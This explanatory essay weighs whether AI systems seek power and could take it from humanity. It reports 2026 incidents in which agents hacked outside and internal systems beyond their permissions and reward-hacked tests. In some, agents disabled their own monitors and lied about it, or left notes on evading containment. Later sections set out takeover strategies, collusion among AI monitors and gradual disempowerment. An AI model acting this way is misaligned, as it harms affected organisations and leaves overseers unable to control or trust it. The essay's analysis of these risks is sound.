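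METR's conclusions have important limits. Its staff had too little time to check the table of motives carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the period under study, which ended on 13 July. The study did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

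OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the whole episode in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Its technical report on the incident names two lessons for alignment: reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended work) is common in training and tests, and persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) mentions agents that cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which suggests that the subject of the test was not the whole problem.

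### What were agents after in the other incidents?

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one, Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read someone's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. In the third, a research model compromised unrelated accounts before it stopped. In the fourth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

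These cases look less like power-seeking than the Hugging Face breach does. The models had been told to attack something, and at least one of them attacked the wrong target. Two of them also showed some inclination to stop. Anthropic first described the cases as failures of operations more than of alignment. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that by September Anthropic was putting more of the blame on the models, whose biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to do what the faulty set-up allowed. Recklessness is a fault, but it is different from wanting more power.

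Many of the OpenAI cases began with an agent looking something up. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. In September, an agent trying to identify the author of a blog post got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI told the press that agents that tried to bypass protections on American government websites had been looking for reliable public information.

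The agents in these cases used their access as a short cut to an answer. They broke rules, but they did not gain much that would help with anything else. The number of cases is more worrying than any one of them. OpenAI notified more than a hundred organisations and began searching about 50 petabytes of data for others, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Some of the activity had no obvious use. In at least 53 cases an agent copied an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to somewhere else, and agents left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

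Two cases from October come closer to an attempt to escape human control, because the agents weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed its own monitor while moving a program and had then told the programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

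Both agents had a possible excuse in their instructions. The one that silenced the alerts had earlier been told not to send messages in a workplace chat program, and it apparently applied this to the alerts. The other was copying the design of an existing program that had no monitor. But both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. A misunderstood instruction explains the false denial much less well than it explains why an agent would remove a monitor, although an agent might also lie just to make its work look finished.

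On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a stranger case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email. It happened on 17 October, during the training of an internal research model. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that when the agent's record of its work grew too long, the system replaced it with an accurate summary. The agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It assumed that a colleague had rebuilt its workspace and began writing a replacement script that would send a hidden copy of each message to an unauthorised address.

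Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, reports that the agent called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning. That fits OpenAI's guess that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The model may have reproduced an attack of the kind it was learning to resist. It is hard to see what it could have gained from sending the emails to someone it regarded as an attacker. Schock adds that the agent kept going after seeing its real task again, so confusion about the task can't be the whole explanation.

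The cases with the most alarming descriptions are among the hardest to judge. The headline of *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* discusses a Reuters report of notes describing how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. Such notes could help later agents gain power, and they might be a better sign of a lasting aim than anything in the Hugging Face breach. But an agent might also write them because a restriction had hindered its task and it expected other agents to have the same problem. Investigators would need the agents' reasoning and a full account of what they had been asked to do to choose between these explanations.

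### Had people already lost control?

Stuart Russell said in a November speech that OpenAI had, at least for a time, lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He warned that the same thing could easily happen in financial markets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives his description some support. It reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. On the same day, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access for itself.

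The delays also support his view. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Even after OpenAI improved its monitoring, the September agent that reached the outside chatbot kept running for about two and a half hours, although an automatic monitor caught it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the case three minutes later.

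Security experts tend to see the incidents so far as a more familiar problem. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they had generally been security incidents. He would not predict the future, and he thinks alignment is much harder to work on than security. But if the immediate risk is that agents will access systems they shouldn't, he thinks better security may be a more achievable place to start.

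There is plenty of evidence for his view too. Anthropic left its tests connected to the internet, and OpenAI's agents shared a system that was never designed to keep users apart. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring, of the kind OpenAI already used on its public products, would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues write in the *Singapore Consensus* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But agents do strain those methods. Hall notes that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne thinks that when thousands of motivated agents work together, they will eventually find a way past the defences.

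The security reading better explains how the agents got out and what companies should fix first. It explains much less about why hundreds of agents tried to get out when their job was to break into a test program. Weak security gave them the opportunity, but the number that took it suggests a problem with the agents as well. Anthropic's change of mind about its own incidents also supports this conclusion.

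Russell's wording is a little too strong, however, if it suggests that the agents resisted a serious effort to take back control. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack. The agents' actions in July don't show whether more capable systems could have prevented this.

### How do developers judge the risk now?

Developers have become more worried in their assessments, although these have not all measured the same thing. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", though all of them behaved in concerning ways in simulated settings. By September 2026, Anthropic was attributing real break-ins partly to its models' own recklessness. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, personally put the chance of AI killing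 all humans within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate concerns future systems and is separate from Anthropic's rating of its current ones.

OpenAI is less certain. After the October cases, it said it was still trying to find out whether its models had simply been overzealous or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring, and it began developing tests for this tendency. It also decided not to put the model from the September incident back into training. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

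OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

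On the evidence so far, AI systems do sometimes seek power as a means to other goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access because it might help them, or other agents, pass a test, and they took it knowing that they had no permission. In other cases the word "power" hardly applies, as with the agents that bypassed a website's protections to look up public information, or the one that wrote a script to email an attacker it had imagined. There is no good evidence yet that any system has sought power for its own sake. The shutdown experiments and the agents that volunteered to crash their own programs also give some reason to doubt that today's models place much value on their own survival.

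This is not very reassuring, because the usual argument for catastrophe requires only that an AI take power as a means to some other goal, and the agents in July did so on a small scale. Their goal of passing the test was also small, and they could achieve it without controlling anyone. Nobody has yet tested what such agents would do if passing required something much worse.

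## Could AI systems take power from humanity as a whole?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access to part of one company's cloud, which is far less power than control of a country. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking by AI systems would grow until it disempowered humanity as a whole. He gave this a probability of only 40%, even assuming that power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

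In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth the way humans do now (Christiano and Wiblin). Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have about as much success as one person trying to stop the US military.

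### What advantages could AI systems have?

Speed is the most obvious advantage AI systems could have over people. If an AI worked fifty times as fast as a person, it could do almost a year's work in the week a government spent deciding how to respond. AI systems are also easy to copy. Each new surgeon needs years of training, but a company can run a second copy of a trained model as soon as it has the hardware, and the copy has every skill of the original. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

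A system trying to take power would also need skills such as hacking, persuasion and weapons development. It might not need a body. Gang leaders have run their businesses from prison with little more than a telephone. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines powerful AI partly by what it could do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people.

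Persuasion could be especially useful to an AI resisting shutdown, because shutting down a widely used AI would require many engineers, officials and companies to cooperate. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether an AI was out of control or their government was abusing one.

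An AI might not have to seize much if people had already put it in charge of payments, power grids or weapons for ordinary commercial reasons, because it could just stop taking orders.

AI systems have one weakness that human plotters lack. They run on chips and electricity, and people still make the chips and repair the power lines. An AI that defeated humanity next year would not stay in power for long if it couldn't replace broken electrical transformers. It would need either capable robots or a large number of people who kept working because they were afraid, well paid or unaware of whom they were working for. Most successful coups also depend on people who took no part in them but keep doing their jobs.

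### One system far ahead, or many acting together?

In the older scenario, one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. An AI with this advantage would not need anyone's cooperation, but it would first have to pull away from its rivals quickly, keep its lead until it could use it, and avoid alarming the people around it while they could still switch it off.

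The lead a developer would need for this depends on the pace of progress. At today's pace, a developer that is six months ahead has a somewhat better product. If AI research sped up so much that ten years of progress took one year, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and the leading system's rivals might be badly out of date.

The other version needs no such leader. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a world that relies on many automated systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failure makes conditions less familiar for the others, which start to fail too, until people can no longer recover control. The systems don't have to plan this together. Each might behave well only while people can punish it, and all of them could detect at about the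 same time that people no longer can.

This version requires the interests of many systems to agree, at least for a while. Copies of one model are the most likely allies, but identical goals are not always enough. Copies want the same outcome if they care about the state of the world, such as how many bridges there are, but they may be rivals if each cares only about its own score.

The agents in July each had their own task and score, yet some volunteered to hurt their own chances to help others. Amodei calls the swarm "a fanatically devoted collective" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length. That is a bit strong, since many of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their own runs. Anthropic says that its own incidents involved single agents with no coordination, according to AgenPress'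 *Dario Amodei (CEO di Anthropic): "L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet* (2026). But Anthropic's agents had less opportunity to cooperate, so the lack of coordination doesn't show that its models would refuse to.

The chance of a takeover depends heavily on how many separate decisions are involved. Suppose 20 AI systems run a country's infrastructure, a takeover needs at least 15 of them, and each has a 50% chance of being willing to join. If their choices are independent, the chance that 15 or more are willing is about 2%. If all 20 are copies that always choose alike, the chance is 50%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between because they have different instructions and have seen different things; one might be guarding a server that another is attacking.

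AI systems plotting a revolt would also have trouble trusting each other. An agent invited to join can't easily tell whether the invitation comes from another agent or from a tester checking its loyalty. Even a genuine ally might turn on it later, when there are no humans left to oppose. People could also offer a better deal to any system that reported the plot. Systems from different developers would face these same problems and might have quite different goals, although similar training could leave them with similar flaws.

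### Would people correct the early failures?

An AI that tries to take power will probably fail the first time, and the failure would give people a clear warning. This is largely why Carlsmith had doubts about his own fifth premise. Suppose safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. If people fix the problem permanently after the first failure, the AI gets only one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. If people carry on as before and the AI makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

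In response to the July breach, OpenAI improved its monitoring and agreed to let outsiders examine its models, but in October it still found agents that had switched off alerts or removed a monitor. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Fewer visible failures might therefore mean that the systems have become safer, or that they are better at hiding misbehaviour.

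A more capable AI might also wait to act until it was likely to succeed. The systems that people caught would then be the reckless ones, and people would learn little about the patient ones by correcting those. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers regularly replace their models. An AI that delays its attempt for a year may no longer be running by then, and its successor may have other goals. Such an AI would have a reason to act early, when people have a better chance of stopping it.

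Christiano worries that people will notice the danger but be unable to stop. In the lecture Gibbs reports, he said the brakes on AI development may already be too weak and argued for slowing down immediately until they are better. In an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he explained that someone might steal a dangerous model that a company is holding back, or the methods for building it. The company could then no longer prevent the danger by stopping its own work, and the thief would probably be less careful. Amodei is somewhat more hopeful. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

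Much of this disagreement is about how something like the July breach would go with a far more capable model. Christiano thinks people might never recover. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, calls this claim a key crux and suspects that many people don't believe it. He finds it plausible because an AI that had secretly taken over its own grading might compromise the whole company to protect what it had done, and then go further to protect that. He also lists ways it could end much better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in the computers, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time.

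An agent that wanted only to pass one test would have little reason to keep seeking power once it had passed. To have reason to take power from humanity as a whole, an agent would need a more lasting goal, such as keeping its score high indefinitely, because people could always threaten that goal by taking back control.

### Is capability the same as power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the step for a more basic reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" to mean both capability and power, and so assume that increasing one must increase the other. They still expect AI to be important. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

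They point out that people thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power over their surroundings. The difference comes from technology and the institutions people built around it. AI is one more such technology, so better AI also makes the people who use it more powerful. An AI should therefore be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and it has much less of an advantage over them than over people without such tools.

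They also argue that new abilities affect the world slowly. Researchers have to turn a method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine. Some knowledge also comes only from real-world tests, such as a drug trial that takes two years.

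These delays give people many chances to decide what an AI may do. Companies can restrict its access to what it needs, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, all without knowing its goals. A system would also have to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes orders too literally, or takes resources it shouldn't have, to fail long before it gains real power. They conclude that safety work should focus on keeping capability from turning into power, and on making society more resilient when something goes wrong.

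The best answer is that this mostly describes power that people give to an AI, whereas the worry is about power it takes. The agents in July were still in training and testing when they gained control of computers that nobody had assigned to them. They had no product or customers, and nobody had promoted them from smaller jobs to larger ones. The computers were already connected and working, so the agents did not have to wait for anyone to rebuild a factory. Extending trust gradually is also a weaker safeguard when a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

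Even so, controlling computers gives only limited power. Criminals have taken over very large numbers of them without governing anyone. To rule people, an AI would also need something like soldiers, robots, public support or a threat that governments took seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such things usually take time to acquire. Their argument is strong against a sudden takeover in a world much like the present one, but less reassuring about a world that has already given AI systems a lot of authority, or one in which AI research speeds up enormously.

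### Would other AI systems help to defend people?

Banks, governments and security companies will have their own AI systems to help defend against an attacking AI. Defenders can use these systems openly, give them most of the available hardware and have them repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Developers can also question a captured model, test it thousands of times and examine its internal workings.

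A conspiracy needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent, because a single honest report may be enough to raise the alarm. If 20 AI monitors see signs of a plot and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is about one in a million. If the monitors are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that none reports it is 50%.

A guard from the same family as the attacker may therefore share its faults. An older or simpler model might be easier to trust but too weak to follow what the newer one is doing. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano said that neither supervision by weaker models nor monitoring of a model's written reasoning has yet proved effective at controlling advanced AI. Using guards from several developers would help if their models fail in different ways.

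### What would an intelligence explosion change?

I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today people more often call the process recursive self-improvement. In practice, it would mean AI systems doing the research that leads to the next AI systems.

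A rapid explosion would weaken every reply discussed so far. People would have less time to learn from failures, and AI systems would change within weeks, much faster than institutions, which take decades to change. Defensive systems could become obsolete before anyone finished installing them, and one developer might gain a lead that nobody could close. Gibbs reports that Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months.

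Whether AI progress explodes depends on how much research speeds up as AI improves and how much harder each further improvement is. Suppose AI does all the research, every doubling of its ability doubles its research speed, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
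| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the first case, all the later doublings combined would take less than another year, until they ran into a physical limit. In the last case, progress slows down even though AI does all of its own research.

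Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion is a remarkable claim and that its leading defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have not supported its assumptions about growth. One reason he gives is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects progress to run into bottlenecks and physical limits, and he notes that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving at a steady rate.

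The figure for chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because density doubled about twenty times over that period. Each doubling therefore needed only about 15% more work than the last. According to the table, progress at that rate would be fast enough for an explosion. Thorstad's chess example is a stronger objection because it casts doubt on an assumption behind the table. If doubling the computing power makes an AI only slightly better at research, the process could gradually stop even if ideas are not getting much harder to find.

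Bottlenecks also limit how much AI could speed up research. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to finish, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least nine tenths of the work.

There is now some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Christiano, quoted by thezvi, says the data are consistent with its pace having roughly doubled over the last 6 to 12 months, even after accounting for diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that three METR researchers spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. In two months, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about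 two thirds, though he said the data deserved little confidence.

A doubling is a large change, and it is evidence against the view that diminishing returns would cancel out AI's help with research. But it could happen even if half the work could not be sped up, so it doesn't show that a tenfold increase is coming.

### How close were AI systems by late 2026?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They saw early signs of some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that could enable one. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that they also called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

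Later measurements suggest the description of what AI can do went out of date quickly. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems completed less than 2% of them acceptably, and by November they completed about 40%, according to Infobae. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. That is his own judgment, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check many of the answers.

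Such results make it harder to argue that AI systems lose track of any long task. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system could keep power while people tried to take it back, which no freelance job requires. The July breach is more relevant, because the agents combined hacking, planning and cooperation over several days, but Hugging Face was able to shut them out. Nobody has shown that existing systems could survive a determined effort to remove them.

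In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to get rid of. He did not predict that one would do so. Tom's Guide quotes him as estimating the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, with more to come if AI becomes more powerful without proper safeguards. Even that much damage might fall short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and well short of the fifth. A botnet on that scale could still make later steps easier, because it would give the agents computing power that no single company could switch off.

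Christiano's warnings go all the way to takeover, and his estimates rose during the autumn.

| When | What he estimated | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | About one in three |
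| November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About one in two |

The September figures come from Infobae, and the November ones from Patel and from Christiano and Wiblin. The last estimate has no time limit and describes a path that Christiano hopes nobody will take, so headlines that give his view as 50% leave out an important condition. He says any number here is a subjective opinion, because there is no model to calculate it from and no set of similar events to compare it with. His opinion is still worth taking seriously because he has worked on the problem for years.

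Antena 3 reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for AI to wipe out humanity in the near term, though he accepts that it could worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He disagrees with Christiano less than it seems, because Marcus was talking about extinction, and Christiano thinks people might survive a takeover.

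## How could people lose power without any AI seeking it?

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a takeover, in which AI systems take power that people are trying to keep. Companies, governments and audiences would replace human work with AI because it was cheaper or better, and institutions that no longer needed people would slowly stop serving them. The argument first appeared in January 2025, and Kulveit and colleagues presented this version at a machine-learning conference in July.

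80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer spending and their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
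4. AI may replace people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make the problem worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The word "roughly" allows for wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours points out that the human population has still grown enormously, and that people have become richer and now live longer.

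People control institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an implicit kind of control, which people have because institutions cannot function without them. AI could remove this implicit control by doing people's work, even if no law changed. For example, a village theatre that relies on volunteers will arrange rehearsals around their jobs, although no rule requires it. If machines took over the lights, the scenery and the ticket sales, the volunteers might keep their votes at the annual meeting, but the director would have much less reason to ask which evenings suited them.

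### The economy

Companies need people as workers and customers. They have to pay workers enough to turn up, and workers spend their wages on things they want, which gives other companies a reason to make those things.

AI that does the same work for less money weakens companies' need for people as both workers and customers. Workers who are easy to replace can't demand much, and if total wages fall, workers have less to spend. Companies then do better by selling to whoever still has money, which could include AI-run companies that buy chips, electricity and land. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an extreme version in which AI makes purchasing and investment decisions at great speed, more and more money goes to AI infrastructure, and the industries that serve people run short of capital.

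A company that disliked this trend would find it hard to resist alone. Suppose two accountancy firms each charge £100 for a tax return that costs them £90 to prepare. One switches to AI, which cuts its cost to £40, so it lowers its price to £60. If the other firm matches that price and keeps its staff, it loses £30 on every return. Its owner may prefer to employ people, but she can't sustain that loss for long.

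Companies that adopt AI early don't feel they are losing control, because their profits are rising. 80,000 Hours suggests that the problem could appear later, when a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls because the AI had a better strategy. The directors would still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but they would lose money whenever they did.

### Culture

Songs, news, beliefs and customs have mostly spread through people. Somebody has to like a song enough to sing it, and a custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to lose followers. This has been only a partial check, since plenty of propaganda and harmful fashions spread anyway.

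AI can cheaply produce articles, films and conversation adapted to each person. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using it to make more and more addictive content, which changes what people want and eventually becomes a tool of political persuasion. A diner who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but consumer choice is a weaker check on a product that can change the consumer's taste.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which people keep writing novels and making films, but values that support human welfare gradually disappear from view. This can happen without censorship, because those values score badly with the systems that decide what to show. A publisher that refused to use AI to hold people's attention would lose readers to one that did, much as the accountancy firm lost customers.

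### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will refuse. Even cruelty carried out quietly usually requires thousands of officials to cooperate.

If AI did the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers, a government could manage with far fewer people who might refuse its orders. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, summarises the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear as an effective state without democratic participation.

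The early stages might be popular. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. Officials discover only later that they don't understand the systems behind important services well enough to change them. By then it may be hard to go back, especially for a country whose rivals let AI run their armies and tax offices. Elections could continue throughout. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes representatives who still vote but only approve what AI systems recommend.

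### An invented example of a state that stops needing its workers

The numbers in this example are invented. A government collects 90 billion crowns a year in taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and 10 billion from companies run mostly by AI. It spends 20 billion a year on health and education. If it stopped this spending, people would be less able to work, and the revenue from workers would fall by a quarter. Over 20 years, AI-run companies take over most of the economy.

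| Year | Revenue from workers | Revenue from AI-run companies | Health and education as a share of revenue | Revenue lost if the government cuts them | Net effect of the cut on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 billion | 10 billion | 20% | 22.5 billion | −2.5 billion |
| 10 | 60 billion | 60 billion | 17% | 15 billion | +5 billion |
| 20 | 15 billion | 185 billion | 10% | 3.75 billion | +16.25 billion |

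At the start, cutting health and education spending would cost the government more than it saved, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for the public would keep it. Once revenue from workers drops below 80 billion, the cut would save money overall. By year 20, the government can afford the spending more easily than ever, but it no longer has a selfish reason to continue it.

Workers also lose a way to object. A general strike that stopped all revenue from workers for a month would reduce the government's yearly revenue by 7.5% at the start and by about 0.6% in year 20. If the 185 billion in year 20 came from five companies of equal size, any one of them could reduce the government's revenue by 18.5% by moving abroad.

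A government may still keep the spending to win elections. The example also assumes that the government can tax the AI-run companies, which may be optimistic. Wossnig (2026) built a computer model, described in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, in which the lasting profit from automation is a licence fee for AI that goes to owners abroad. In the model, taxes on company profits, robots or computing fail to collect most of this money, and only a tax in the country where it is earned, such as a digital services tax, can collect it. If the government in the example could collect only 10 billion from AI-run companies in year 20, its total revenue would be 25 billion, and health and education would take up 80% of it.

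### How losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of power in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend. In the invented country, the five companies could buy newspapers and fund election campaigns. Voters who got their news from those papers might come to see health spending as waste and elect a government that cut the companies' taxes.

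People can lose power in a similar way without advanced AI. The American research institute Brookings, summarizing an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how great inequality damages democratic institutions through corruption, populism and the influence of the rich. Weakened democracies are then less able to reduce inequality. Because this loop is familiar, the argument is easier to believe, but it is also harder to tell how much AI would add to the existing effects of concentrated wealth.

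Losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other without becoming total. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on an invented scale, each point of economic loss causes 0.6 points of political loss, and each point of political loss causes 0.5 points of economic loss. The original 10 points then lead to a further economic loss of 3 points, then 0.9, and so on, and the total economic loss levels off at about 14. But if each lost point causes a loss of 1.2 points in the other domain, the original 10 lead to a further economic loss of 14.4, and the losses keep growing until people have no influence left.

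Only the runaway case leads to permanent disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of GRADUAL DISEMPOWERMENT in Post-AGI governance* produces it in a simulation of the economy, politics and culture. Governments in the model deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural risks until they can no longer recover. The simulation shows that a particular set of assumptions can lead to this outcome, but the result depends almost entirely on how strong the links between the economy, politics and culture are, which the simulation can't establish for any real society.

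### Kasirzadeh's two types of risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) had already proposed that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly. She contrasts decisive risk, which comes from abrupt and dire events, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually cross critical thresholds. Her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society by itself, but together they could leave it so fragile that a later shock caused an irreversible collapse.

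Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe slow processes. Kasirzadeh's ends with important systems breaking down, but in the one Kulveit et al. describe, those systems could run more efficiently than ever while doing less and less for people. A government that watched for bank failures and power cuts might therefore get some warning of the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes but fail to notice gradual disempowerment, because banks and power grids could still be working well.

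Like the distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control, hers leaves open whether any AI seeks power.

### Hasn't automation made people better off before?

Looms, tractors and computers replaced a great deal of human work, but most people in the countries that adopted them became richer, and many gained the right to vote during the same period. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any argument that machines are about to make people unnecessary.

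The usual reply is that earlier machines took over some tasks but left people needed for others. A farm labourer replaced by a tractor could work in a factory, whose owner then depended on him. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that replaces human thought as well as labour. If AI could learn each new job sooner and more cheaply than the people who had lost the old one, those people might have no other work to move into.

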